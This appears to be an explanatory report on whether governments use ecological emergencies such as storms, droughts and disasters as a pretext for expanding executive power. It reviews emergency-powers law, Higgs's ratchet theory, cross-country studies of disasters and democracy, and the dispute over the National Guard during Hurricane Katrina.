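# Could ecological emergencies become the pretext for AI-enabled concentration of state power?

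## What emergency powers are and how they can outlast a crisis

Emergency powers are legal powers that loosen the ordinary limits on a government and that it may use only in a crisis. A government activates them by formally declaring a state of emergency, though the name differs by country. Governments have used them in wars, after terrorist attacks, in financial crashes and in the COVID-19 pandemic. They also use them in ecological emergencies, which are crises in the natural environment such as storms, droughts, heatwaves, wildfires or the collapse of an ecosystem.

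The concern is that a government could use an ecological emergency to gain power it would not otherwise get, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could help it gain or keep that power. Concentration of state power here means a shift of power to the executive (a president or prime minister and the agencies under them) from legislatures, courts, local governments or citizens. The concern combines three claims: emergencies expand executive power, the expansion persists after the danger has passed, and AI makes the expansion larger or harder to reverse, for instance by letting a small staff watch many people. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, a government might take sweeping powers after a flood and hand all of them back, or it might keep them for decades without help from AI.

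Few scholars dispute that emergencies expand executive power. Vermeule (2008), an American law professor who defends strong executives in a crisis, agrees that they usually gain authority, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would grant. Scholars disagree more sharply about whether these powers outlast the crisis, which depends partly on how the powers work.

### How a state of emergency works

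The usual justification for emergency powers is speed. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, defines emergencies as sudden, unexpected crises that require immediate action. Existing laws may not cover an event that nobody foresaw, and the legislature may be too slow to pass new ones. Emergency powers let the government respond until the danger passes or the legislature has time to act.

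The executive normally declares an emergency. Some countries require a parliamentary vote before or soon after the declaration, while others let the executive act alone and leave the legislature to object. The US rules are among the more permissive. The president can declare a national emergency without a vote, and the declaration unlocks standby powers in 137 provisions of law. Congress can end the emergency only through a joint resolution, which, as the Cato Institute explains, the president can veto.

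A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which puts the burden on those who want the power to continue. Leaders may still look for a way around it. When President Donald Trump's control of the police in Washington, D.C. was about to reach its 30-day limit in 2025, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep it. Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers covers the city's police.

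Emergency powers written into a constitution are usually harder to remove than those granted by statute, and they may let the government restrict rights directly. Some constitutions, such as Germany's Weimar constitution, contain their own emergency regime. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* describes such regimes as allowing the government to set aside the normal constitutional order. The US Constitution grants the president no express emergency powers, so nearly all of them come from statutes, which cannot override constitutional rights. Courts can check whether a president has stayed within the words of a statute, and the legislature can narrow or take back a power it delegated.

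Governments with large majorities can blur this line. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines five countries that went through autocratization, a measurable decline in their democratic institutions. In Hungary, the government repeatedly amended the constitution's emergency provisions and added emergency regimes through ordinary legislation. During India's emergency under Indira Gandhi in the mid-1970s, a constitutional amendment limited the courts' power to review emergency declarations, and a later amendment reversed that change.

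Governments can gain the equivalent of emergency powers without declaring an emergency, and a count of formal declarations would miss these cases. In 2000, Venezuela's National Assembly passed a temporary enabling law that let President Hugo Chávez rule by decree, which means issuing orders that have the force of law without a vote in parliament. He issued 49 decrees under it. Agencies may also stretch their everyday powers in a crisis. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* gives two American examples from the pandemic, a ban on evictions by the public health agency and a vaccination mandate by the workplace safety agency. Both agencies claimed that they could have acted without any emergency, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

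### Real, exploited and invented dangers

A pretext is a stated reason that hides the real aim. The stated danger may still be real, so proving that a storm happened does not rule out that a government used it as a pretext. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1952 that the country's founders knew how emergencies "afford a ready pretext for usurpation".

The most innocent case is a proportionate response to a real danger. Goitein places most early American declarations close to this case. Apart from those imposing economic sanctions, presidents issued five between 1976 and 2019. All five followed sudden events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina, that at least arguably required immediate action.

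A government can also exploit a real danger. Under the state of emergency that followed Turkey's failed coup of 2016, the government purged judges, civil servants and academics, closed media outlets, removed elected local officials and pushed through a constitution that moved power from parliament to the president.

Finally, a government can invent a danger or stretch an old problem into an emergency. In 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had repeatedly refused the money. Trump himself said "I didn't need to do this," and unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low.

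Leaders are rarely so frank, so other evidence is needed. Measurements that the government does not control, such as rainfall, deaths or border crossings, show whether the danger was there. Whether the government's emergency powers fit the danger is more telling. Researchers at the Israel Democracy Institute found that emergency rule in Hungary often gave the government far-reaching authority unrelated to the crisis.

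The timing of a measure can also help show whether an emergency is a pretext for it. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, discuss a distinction drawn by the legal scholar Mark Tushnet. An emergency can provide new information about a policy's value, as the 2001 attacks did by showing that hijackers might be trained pilots willing to die. Or it can merely remove opposition to something officials already wanted. If a measure was drafted years before the crisis but not adopted, that suggests the second, although it may still have been a good idea.

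A president's conduct after declaring an emergency is perhaps the best guide to whether the president acted in good faith. According to *Manufactured Emergencies*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, presidents who used these powers in good faith treated emergencies as temporary, let them expire and expected to answer to Congress. Courts seldom settle the question, because judges have been reluctant to second-guess a president's finding that an emergency exists.

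### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known argument for why expanded state power can outlast a crisis comes from the American economic historian Robert Higgs. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that state power grows in a crisis and afterwards falls back only part of the way, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) describes five phases, beginning with ordinary politics. In this phase, most large proposals have organised opponents who can block or weaken them, so ambitious plans pile up.

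Government power then expands. Frightened people demand that the government do something, mostly with no particular measure in mind, and trust officials to choose. Officials turn to plans that the government or lobbies already wanted, along with a few new ones. Higgs's example is the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 surveillance and policing law, which was mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long sought. Groups that normally block one another's plans let them through. The executive has the advantage because it can act fastest. Governments also tend to widen surveillance at this stage, and it invariably reaches peaceful critics.

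While the crisis lasts, the managers of emergency programmes defend them and enlarge their budgets, and the public gets used to them. Higgs recalls that young men in the 1950s saw military conscription as one of the bad things that sometimes happen, and that hardly anyone protested.

The ratchet effect occurs in the fourth phase, retrenchment, when the danger has faded and people expect a return to normal. Each programme now has a legislative committee, an agency and private beneficiaries who would all lose if it were abolished. People fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it in the first place, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Agencies also find new missions. The Emergency Fleet Corporation built merchant ships for the First World War, went on building them after the armistice, and became a government shipping line.

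The fifth phase is a new normality that includes residual powers, which are laws, data, equipment or agencies that a government creates for an emergency and keeps after it formally ends. Higgs ranks an opportunist's possible gains from weakest to strongest: new personnel, policies, agencies, statutes and court decisions. A gain can move up this ranking. During the energy crisis of 1973, for example, President Richard Nixon created a Federal Energy Office by executive order. Congress gave it a basis in statute the next year, and by 1977 it had become the Department of Energy. Attitudes also change, since people who believe the government handled one crisis well will trust it with more.

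Higgs draws the result as a graph. It plots the logarithm of an index of the government's combined size, scope and power against time, so that growth at a steady percentage rate appears as a straight line. The crisis lifts the index above this line and retrenchment lowers it again, but it settles higher than it would have been had the earlier trend continued. Higgs therefore expects powers to recede, but not fully. The claim is hard to refute because the graph is schematic and nobody can observe the path a country would have taken without its crisis.

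The economist Tyler Cowen tried to refute Higgs's ratchet theory by comparing countries. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he notes that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Higgs replies, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that economists keep mistaking a theory about the scope and power of government for one about spending, and that the most important legacies are institutions and beliefs. His reply is fair when the concern is concentrated power, since a president can gain authority over police or personal data with little extra spending. But it also makes the theory harder to measure.

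### Posner and Vermeule's reply

After September 2001, civil libertarians argued that judges should hold the executive to normal constitutional limits even in an emergency, because limits once loosened would never fully tighten again. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule respond that defenders of this ratchet theory had not shown what mechanism would let constitutional powers rise and then stop them from falling. They also argue that the theory makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the change, since sensible citizens would bargain for limits if they could foresee that temporary powers would reliably become permanent.

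Posner and Vermeule argue that the long rise of executive power, which looks like a ratchet, more plausibly follows from technological and demographic change than from a string of emergencies, and that individual rights may have grown over the same period. Even a genuine ratchet need not be bad in their view, since it prevents a return to the old state of affairs, which sometimes deserved to end.

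Some historical evidence suggests that emergency powers recede after a crisis. The Miller Center's *A president's license to lead has always been temporary* describes how American voters lost patience with crisis government after both world wars, under Woodrow Wilson and then Harry Truman. Posner, reviewing Mary Dudziak's book *War Time* in *The New Republic*, accepts that American wartime laws outlived the Second World War by a few years, but points out that the war did end.

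Higgs seems to have the stronger argument about why agencies and statutes created in emergencies outlast them. Organised groups that benefit from a power have reason to defend it, and repealing a law is harder than passing one. These reasons explain less about powers from which no agency or supplier profits. Posner and Vermeule's own list of the good that emergencies have done also supports Higgs's claim that emergency measures persist. They write that Americans owe social security, labour regulation and the administrative state to the Great Depression. All three outlasted it by generations, so the disagreement over these examples is about whether their persistence was welcome.

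The two accounts lead to different expectations in any given case. If Higgs is right, many of the measures will turn out to predate the crisis, and the state will give up only some of its added powers afterward. Those that remain will be backed by an agency, a supplier or a statute, and the state will enter the next emergency with more power than it had before this one. If Posner and Vermeule are right, powers will shrink as the danger does, and any that remain will have a cause that is also present in countries with no emergency. Surveillance is the hard case for telling the accounts apart, because police forces also buy cameras and software when there is no emergency.

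The outcome may also depend mostly on who is in office. The Israel Democracy Institute concludes that emergencies sped up democratic decline where a government was already dismantling democracy, and that many democracies have come through emergencies intact. However, all five countries it studied were stable democracies that later declined, so the study can show how an emergency speeds up a decline but not how often one starts it.

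### Why an ecological emergency may differ

Goitein's definition fits a hurricane or a wildfire, but it fits a long drought or the gradual collapse of a fishery poorly, because a legislature has months or years to pass ordinary laws. A government that declares an emergency anyway has a weaker justification. Still, the danger is real and persistent, so critics cannot dismiss it as an invention. They have to argue that the response is disproportionate, which is a harder case to win in public.

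Wars usually end with a surrender or a treaty, after which officials must explain why they still need wartime powers. Climate change has no such end date, and American counter-terrorism shows how long an emergency without a clear end can last. President George W. Bush declared an emergency on 14 September 2001, and every president since has extended it, as Michael McConnell recounts in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*.

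Ecological emergencies also recur. Higgs's graph shows a single crisis, but *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces work that extends the model to "compounded" crises, in which several emergencies, real or perceived, add to the growth of government. Another paper in the collection treats the United States and China as rivals that keep alarming each other with their measures, which leaves government powers little chance to shrink. These papers deal with nuclear weapons and foreign policy, so they apply to floods and fires only by analogy. Similarly, if the fire season returns before last year's emergency powers have lapsed, there is little time for retrenchment.

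Two features of ecological emergencies could limit the abuse of emergency powers. First, when a danger returns every summer, a legislature can prepare for it in winter by setting fixed rules and limits. The chapter *The Ethics of Emergency* opens with a passage in which Niccolò Machiavelli urges republics to do this, because breaking the law for good ends sets a precedent that others will use as a pretext for bad ones. Second, a storm has no sympathisers for a government to hunt. Higgs found that American governments spied on critics and jailed them less in peacetime emergencies than in wars, though they still sometimes did so.

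### Six questions for every case

Emergencies as different as a hurricane, a pandemic and a declaration of martial law become comparable when the same questions apply to each:

- What triggered the emergency, and was the danger real, stretched or invented?
- What power did the executive gain, and at whose expense?
- Which tools did it use, from decrees and troops to phone data and cameras?
- How long did the powers last, set against the danger itself?
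- What ended them: an expiry date, a court, a legislature, an election or the government's own decision?
- What stayed behind after the formal end?

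## Storms, disasters and democracy in cross-country data

Anyone looking for rulers who exploited a storm will find some, but will miss those who provided relief and then returned to ordinary politics. Cross-country studies reduce this bias by comparing what happened to democracy after every recorded disaster or declared emergency over several decades.

Cross-country studies have produced conflicting results. Storms seem to have made small island countries less democratic, while disasters of all kinds seem to have made countries in general slightly freer for a few years. Declared emergencies are associated with democratic decline, though apparently not when they are declared because of a natural disaster.

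### Storms as a natural experiment

Countries that suffer badly in disasters differ from others in many ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the disasters. They are often poorer, for instance, and poverty may itself weaken democracy. *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) gets around this problem by studying storms in island countries between 1950 and 2020. Storms form over the ocean, and wind and sea temperature determine their paths, so governments cannot influence when they arrive or how hard they hit. Economists call this a natural experiment because storms strike countries much as if a researcher had assigned them at random.

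Islands also suit the experiment because a storm often crosses most of a small island, so nearly the whole electorate lives through it. In a large country, a storm strikes one region, and any effect on national politics is hard to detect. Of the 47 island countries in the data, 35 had at least one storm after 1950 and 12, including Iceland and Singapore, had none. The main estimates leave out very small islands as well as Australia and Indonesia.

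The storm data come from two sources. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, lists storms that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a call for foreign help or a declared emergency. A government looking for a pretext could therefore put a weak storm on the list by declaring an emergency. The second source avoids this problem by recording the track, wind speed and air pressure of storms of any size. The researchers use these records to build an index of each country's physical exposure to storms in each year.

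Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose that one island's democracy score falls by a point in the year after a storm, while the score of a storm-free island stays where it was. The gap between the two changes, one point, is the estimated effect of the storm. This works only if the two scores would have moved in parallel without the storm. In simplified form, the model is:

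Polity2(i,t) = α(i) + ρ(i)·t + φ(t) + δ·Storm(i,t−1) + controls + error

Here *i* is the country and *t* is the year. α(i) captures a country's permanent features, such as its location, and ρ(i)·t captures its own long-run trend, which may go back to its colonial history. φ(t) captures shocks that hit every country in the same year, such as a global financial crisis. The controls are the previous year's income per person and openness to trade. After accounting for all of these, δ is the effect of last year's storms on this year's democracy score.

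That score, Polity2, runs from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a mature democracy. It measures how freely political groups compete, how openly a country chooses its leaders and how much other institutions constrain them.

### How large the fall is

The main finding is that storms lower the Polity2 score by 0.85 points in the following year, or 4.25% of the full 20-point scale. This figure is the 0.625-point fall for each unit of the physical index multiplied by 1.36, the index's average in years with storms. An island that starts at 4.7, the average score in storm years, would fall to just under 3.9. A yes-or-no measure of whether a major storm struck gives a slightly smaller fall of 0.69 points.

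Polity2 scores countries in whole points, so the 0.85-point loss is an average across islands. Most islands could be losing one point, or a few could be losing many points while the rest lose none. The second pattern would look more like an occasional seizure of power than a general decline in democracy.

The estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.6 points. Rahman and colleagues mark the result as significant at the 1% level in their main table, but a later table gives a p-value of 0.03, which means that a result at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if storms had no effect. The p-value of 0.03 fits the standard error better.

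Several checks support the finding. Democracy scores show little trend in the years before a storm, then fall visibly after it. The effect disappears when each storm's date is moved by ten years or when the storms are shuffled at random. The key results also hold when the storm-free islands are excluded, which addresses the concern that Iceland and Haiti are too different to compare.

The effect lasts six to seven years. Rahman and colleagues add up the yearly effects of an average storm year and get a total of more than five points. That averages roughly 0.8 points a year, so the total should not be read as a five-point drop after a storm. They suggest that repeated storms help explain why Haiti, Fiji and the Philippines have remained relatively authoritarian, because the next storm arrives before the country has recovered from the last. Because the effect eventually dies out, it fits a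 slow retreat of state power better than a permanent ratchet.

Rahman and colleagues find no effect in the average coastal or landlocked country. On the yes-or-no measure, the estimate for coastal countries is almost exactly zero, and precise enough to rule out a fall as large as the one on islands. The physical index is less conclusive, because its estimate for coastal countries, −0.28 points per unit, has a margin of error wide enough to include the island result. The researchers treat the null result as support for their theory, since a storm that hits only part of a country should matter less to its national politics. The null result also limits how widely the island finding applies, because most of the world's people live in coastal or landlocked countries.

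### Relief in exchange for repression

Rahman and colleagues use a game between a government and its citizens to explain why a storm would make a government more autocratic. The government moves first, deciding at the same time whether to provide relief and whether to act democratically or autocratically. The citizens then decide whether to rebel.

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting with the last move. Citizens who have lost their homes and receive nothing have good reason to rebel. Those who receive effective relief do not, even if the government also tightens its control. The government can foresee this and expects a rebellion to harm it more than providing relief would, so it provides relief. It also prefers to be autocratic, because an autocratic government has better-prepared armed forces and can put down unrest more easily. In the only equilibrium,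 an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its choice, the government provides relief and rules autocratically, and citizens do not rebel, in effect accepting repression in exchange for relief.

Rahman and colleagues use the historical example of Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930. Three and a half weeks later, Hurricane San Zenón hit the capital, Santo Domingo, and killed 2,000 people. Trujillo imposed martial law, which lasted until 1934. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees and authorised him to take whatever steps he thought necessary to raise money and distribute relief. The biographer Ornes, quoted in the paper, credits Trujillo with prompt and sweeping help for the victims, but also calls the hurricane in many respects "a blessing for Trujillo".

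Much of what he did under these powers had little to do with the storm. According to another biographer, Hicks, Trujillo used the storm as an excuse to have political prisoners tortured and killed. He forced poor people who had lost their shelter to move far outside the city. He also burned thousands of bodies, supposedly of storm victims, in the city centre, citing public health. By 1934, Ornes writes, Trujillo had silenced the opposition or driven it underground. He then demanded open support from everyone and treated indifference as subversion. He could usually win people over with a short spell in jail followed by the offer of a public post.

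The case fits the definition of a pretext with a real danger behind it. The hurricane passed quickly, but the emergency powers lasted about four years, and little open opposition remained when martial law ended. However, Trujillo was already president when the storm struck. It may have helped him consolidate power faster, but it cannot explain how he became president, and he might have found another pretext without it. The case also falls twenty years before the study's data begin, so it illustrates the theory but does not add to the statistical evidence.

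The data give the game some support. After major storms, island countries' political rights worsen by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale compiled by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom. Once the statistical model includes political rights, the separate effect of storms on Polity2 disappears. Rahman and colleagues conclude that storms harm democracy through restrictions on rights. That inference is weaker than it looks, because the two scores measure much the same thing, so holding one constant will make almost any influence on the other vanish. The researchers also looked for two other routes, coups and early elections, and found that storms trigger neither.

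Foreign aid may help pay for the bargain. Island countries receive more disaster aid in years with storms, whatever their democracy score, while ordinary development aid does not change. In years with more disaster aid, countries also have fewer political rights and more repression, while the opposite is true in years with more development aid. However, these comparisons do not control for storm severity, and a severe storm could produce both the aid and the repression, so they do not show that donors finance the repression.

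The regressions also don't measure whether citizens accepted a bargain. Rahman and colleagues cite Wood and Wright, who argue that governments step up repression after disasters because grievances rise just as the state's control weakens. Such repression would produce the same fall in democracy without any bargain. Across all countries, democracy scores fall with the share of the population that a storm leaves homeless, but not with the share it kills. This result fits either explanation, because people without homes depend on the government for shelter and may also gather in camps where protest can start.

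### Disasters that loosened control

A larger study, *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024), points the other way. It covers 170 countries from 1960 to 2019, stopping before the pandemic. Its disaster data come from EM-DAT but include every kind of disaster, from floods and droughts to earthquakes and epidemics. It measures democracy with data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which combines ratings from thousands of country experts into indices from 0 to 1. Unlike Polity2, which gives a single score, V-Dem has separate indices for elections, civil society and free expression.

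In years with at least one disaster, free expression rises by 0.021, the availability of alternative sources of information by 0.024, and freedom of association and civil society participation by about 0.02 each. These gains are small, around 2% of the scale. The more detailed ratings show less censorship, less harassment of journalists, less repression of civil society groups and more media criticism of the government. The improvements are largest at the time of the disaster and disappear within three to four years.

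Elections change less, and the results are mixed. The index of clean elections rises by so little that chance could explain it. An index of whether voters choose the main officeholders rises in disaster years, but not by more in years with more disasters. Among the specific ratings, election authorities become somewhat more independent and governments may intimidate voters and candidates less, while vote buying and the overall fairness of elections stay much the same.

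Rydén and colleagues explain the gains with two opposing reactions to a disaster. Citizens mobilise, with volunteers organising relief and journalists asking why buildings collapsed or warnings failed. The government may either tolerate this activity, because it needs the help or cannot stop it, or suppress it as a threat.

Governments have reacted to groups that organise after earthquakes with tolerance, repression or both. In Mexico, the 1985 earthquake killed thousands of people and exposed the incompetence and corruption of an authoritarian government. The ruling party eventually had to recognise opposition groups, which played a large part in the recovery. In Guatemala, communities also organised after an earthquake in 1976, but once they joined forces with political groups, the state treated them as a security threat and responded with violence. After the 1999 earthquake in Turkey,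 the government first accepted the work of civil society groups and later imposed stricter controls on them.

A government can also react too late to keep control. In 1970, the Bhola cyclone killed between 250,000 and 500,000 people in East Pakistan. The central government neglected the victims, and voters turned to a regional party in the election that year. War followed, and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh. The government had not provided the relief that would have won acceptance in Rahman and colleagues' game, and its citizens rebelled.

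Droughts can make politics more democratic. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the economists Brückner and Ciccone reported in 2011 that democracy scores in sub-Saharan Africa rise after poor rains reduce incomes, and that transitions to democracy become more likely. Their results fit a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When work is scarce, people give up less income by protesting, so the threat of revolt becomes more credible and rulers may concede democratic reforms to avoid it. The storm game also begins with a threatened revolt, but in it the government offers material relief rather than political reform.

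Drought may have the opposite effect where democracy already exists. *Extreme Weather Events and the Support for Democracy* (Cerkez, 2025) combines local weather records with interviews of 129,002 people in 16 African countries between 2002 and 2015. About 68% of them preferred democracy to any other kind of government. Drought reduced this support by 2.56%, but only in established democracies. It also lowered trust in government and institutions.

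Cerkez asks why voters would lose faith in the system when they could simply blame the politicians in office. He answers that some of them see an alternative to it. Among people living near development projects funded by China, drought reduced support for democracy by more than 5%. It had no detectable effect among people without such projects nearby or among those near projects funded by the World Bank. Areas where Chinese projects arrived only later also showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the result reflects differences between places that existed before the projects.

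He measures opinion rather than changes in how a country is governed, and a fall of a few per cent would not bring down a democracy. But the result suggests that a government could gain power without much deception, since citizens who have lost some trust in democracy may object less when the executive expands its powers.

### Why the findings differ

Rahman and Rydén's teams study almost the same period, 1950 to 2020 in one case and 1960 to 2019 in the other, so the period cannot explain why they disagree. One team looks at the year after a storm and the other at the year of the disaster, but this doesn't explain the disagreement either, because the gains that Rydén and colleagues find persist into the following years, when the islands' losses should already be visible.

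Islands make up a small share of the 170 countries, and Rahman and colleagues find no decline elsewhere, so a worldwide average could easily hide a decline on islands. That explains why the average shows no decline, but not why other countries would become freer.

The type of disaster may matter more. Rydén and colleagues list two earlier papers by Rahman's team, on earthquakes and on floods, among the studies that link disasters to gains in democracy. Rahman's team therefore found opposite effects for different hazards. An earthquake can reveal which officials took bribes to approve unsafe buildings, whereas people may blame a hurricane on nature and judge the government mainly by the relief it delivers. That explanation is speculative, but it would fit the Mexican and Dominican cases.

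The findings also differ partly because the studies measure democracy differently. Polity2 gives weight to limits on the executive, while the clearest gains in the V-Dem data concern the press and civil society. After a disaster, newspapers could become freer to criticise a president while the president gained power over parliament, which would lower the Polity2 score but raise V-Dem's press measures. Still, the V-Dem index of electoral democracy, which combines several of the components, also rises slightly in disaster years, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole disagreement.

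Finally, the statistical models differ in a way that probably favours the island study. Rahman and colleagues remove each country's own long-run trend, and Rydén and colleagues do not. The yearly number of recorded disasters grew until about 2000, while many countries also became more democratic. Controlling for the year removes changes common to all countries. It does not account for a country that opened up faster than others and, with a freer press, also began to report more of its disasters. Such a country would make disasters appear to help democracy. Rahman and colleagues' physical index avoids this problem because wind speeds do not depend on the press.

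The evidence for a decline in democracy on small islands therefore comes from the better-designed study, though it covers fewer countries. The worldwide gains in democracy are less certain, but even if they are not real, the average larger country would show no effect, so neither study shows that disasters routinely weaken democracy in larger countries.

### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

Nine out of ten constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions, and some give the executive far more power than others. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2022) tests whether these provisions help governments cope with disasters. If the usual justification for emergency powers is right, an executive that can act quickly and without obstruction should save more lives.

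*Emergencies* finds that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of the same severity. The easier it is to declare a state of emergency, the greater the harm to basic human rights. After disasters, autocracies do particularly badly on empowerment rights, which include free speech, assembly and voting. Presidential democracies save more lives than parliamentary ones.

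Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths. Of the several explanations they consider, they find it most plausible that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to enhance their power. A government that uses its new authority to silence critics has less attention for rescue work, and censorship can also suppress reports of where people need help.

This is indirect evidence of a motive, because a high death toll shows that a government failed but not what it intended. Strong emergency powers could lead to more deaths even under a well-meaning president, for example if local officials wait for orders from the capital instead of acting on what they see. Weak administration could also explain the relationship, since countries with this problem may both lose more people in disasters and write more generous emergency powers into their constitutions to compensate. The results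 on rights fit the pretext explanation better, because an honest but clumsy government would have no particular reason to restrict speech after a flood. At the least, the study weakens the claim that saving lives requires a stronger executive.

Some governments also exceed the powers they have. *Emergencies* covers what constitutions allow, while *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examines what governments did in practice. Of the 853 emergency declarations in the second paper's data set, 115 (about 13%) were unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did, although Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found the opposite for the pandemic.

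Surprisingly, unconstitutional declarations of emergency were more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because a stricter rule gives a government more requirements to violate. A count of unlawful emergencies also misses abuse that the law permits, such as Trujillo's under powers that his Congress had voted to give him.

### Declared emergencies and democratic decline

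Other researchers study declarations of emergency rather than disasters. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to see whether democracy was more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Their first draft, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), estimated that erosion was 59% more likely. The revised edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the estimate to 75%. Many accounts still repeat the older figure.

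Both figures are relative, so the size of a 75% increase depends on the risk without an emergency. Neither abstract gives that risk, but a summary of the draft provides enough to estimate it. In that summary, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the two researchers count 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown over about four decades. Sixty democracies over 43 years make at most 2,580 country-years, so 54 cases is roughly 2 per 100 democracies per year. This starting risk is a rough assumption because not all 60 countries were democracies throughout, so the table also shows a lower and a higher one.

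| Assumed yearly risk without an emergency | Risk if 59% higher | Risk if 75% higher | Extra cases per 100 democracies a year, at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.75% | 0.75 |
| 2% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 8.0% | 8.75% | 3.75 |

If a democracy has a 2% risk of eroding in a given year, an emergency raises that risk to 3.5%. Between 96 and 97 of every 100 democracies under emergency rule would still get through the year without eroding. If the yearly risks stayed constant, the risk over five years would be about 16% under a continuous emergency and 10% without one.

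Democratic erosion is also hard to stop once it starts. According to the summary in Good Authority, 86% of the democracies whose decline coincided with a state of emergency eventually collapsed. The summary has no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so it is unclear how much the emergency added to the risk of collapse.

The researchers offer two reasons why emergency powers could cause democratic decline. First, even rulers who want to end democracy now prefer to look democratic, since an open coup may provoke an uprising or foreign intervention. A state of emergency lets them escape legal limits by legal means and gives them a good argument for more power. Second, if they then lose office, their successors inherit the looser rules and have less incentive to restore the old ones while they secure their own position.

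Democratic decline could also lead to emergency declarations. A democracy in trouble has more riots, coup attempts and economic crises, and each of these gives its government a reason to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. In the Philippines, President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo declared a state of emergency after protests in 2001 and declared others in 2003, 2006 and 2009. Repeated declarations like these may be as much a symptom of a weak democracy as a cause of it. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy will also choose to declare an emergency, so the declaration will appear in the data to cause damage that the leader would have done anyway.

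Lührmann and Rooney adjust for other influences, including economic development and inequality, but they cannot adjust for a leader's intentions. They acknowledge this problem in the title of the 2019 draft. They compare states of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of a seriously ill democracy and may also make the illness worse.

Emergencies declared over natural disasters partly avoid the problem of reverse causation, because democratic decline does not cause hurricanes. In the 2024 version of *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt count at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and insist on separating emergencies declared over disasters from those declared over turmoil. The 59% and 75% figures combine the two.

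Rydén and colleagues separated emergencies by cause. Democratic institutions declined after governments declared an emergency over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change after emergencies over terrorist attacks, and improved on most measures after emergencies over natural disasters. They published a table only for the disaster emergencies, so the contrast with the other kinds rests on a brief description. A disaster emergency is estimated to raise free expression by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the effect of a disaster itself. But the measure of disaster emergencies seems to average the answers of several experts and rarely comes near its maximum. A typical variation in that measure goes with a rise of less than 0.02 in free expression.

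Even that small improvement may not come from the emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) report that large disasters more often lead to a declaration of emergency where the constitution gives the legislature more power during one. So the governments that formally declare disaster emergencies may be the more closely supervised ones, while a ruler with few constraints can send in the army without declaring anything.

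## Hurricane Katrina and the rules on using troops at home

Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, most of the city flooded, and well over a thousand people died. President George W. Bush and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, disagreed about who should command the troops. In 2006 their dispute led Congress to widen the president's power to use troops at home, but Congress repealed the change fifteen months later. Police surveillance in New Orleans has lasted much longer, though its connection to the storm is weaker.

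### The dispute over the National Guard

Each American state has a National Guard, a force of mostly part-time soldiers whom the governor commands in a domestic emergency. The president can take command from the governor by "federalising" the Guard, or calling it into federal service. Guard troops under a governor can help the police enforce the law, but the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids federal troops, including a federalised Guard, to do so.

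The main exception is the Insurrection Act of 1807. It lets the president use federal troops or the Guard at home to put down a rebellion, or to enforce the law and protect constitutional rights when a state cannot or will not do so.

Blanco wanted federal troops but not a federal commander for her National Guard. According to Facing South's *Bush politicking delayed Nat'l Guard for a WEEK after Katrina* (2005), her Guard chief asked for federal military help on 30 August, and she phoned Bush the next day to ask for troops immediately. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that the White House proposed a single chain of command two days after the storm and that Blanco rejected it (*Wider Powers for U.S. Forces in Disasters Are Under Review*).

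The White House tried again just before midnight on Friday 2 September, when it sent Blanco a draft memorandum in which she would request a federal takeover of the evacuation, according to a Washington Post report summarised in JURIST's *Federal government tried legal takeover of Katrina operations* (2005). The administration wanted control of the local police as well as the Guard. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Bush's spokesman confirmed that Bush and Blanco had met aboard Air Force One and that she had kept her authority over the Guard.

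Bush had a practical argument for taking command of the Guard, which was that having separate commanders for the Guard and federal troops made the relief effort harder to coordinate while people were still trapped. But Blanco had already asked for federal troops, so the White House did not need command of her Guard to send them. Facing South, which is sharply critical of Bush, blames the delay on his demand for command. This doesn't prove that he used the storm as a pretext, since a president who only wanted a faster evacuation might have made the same demand.

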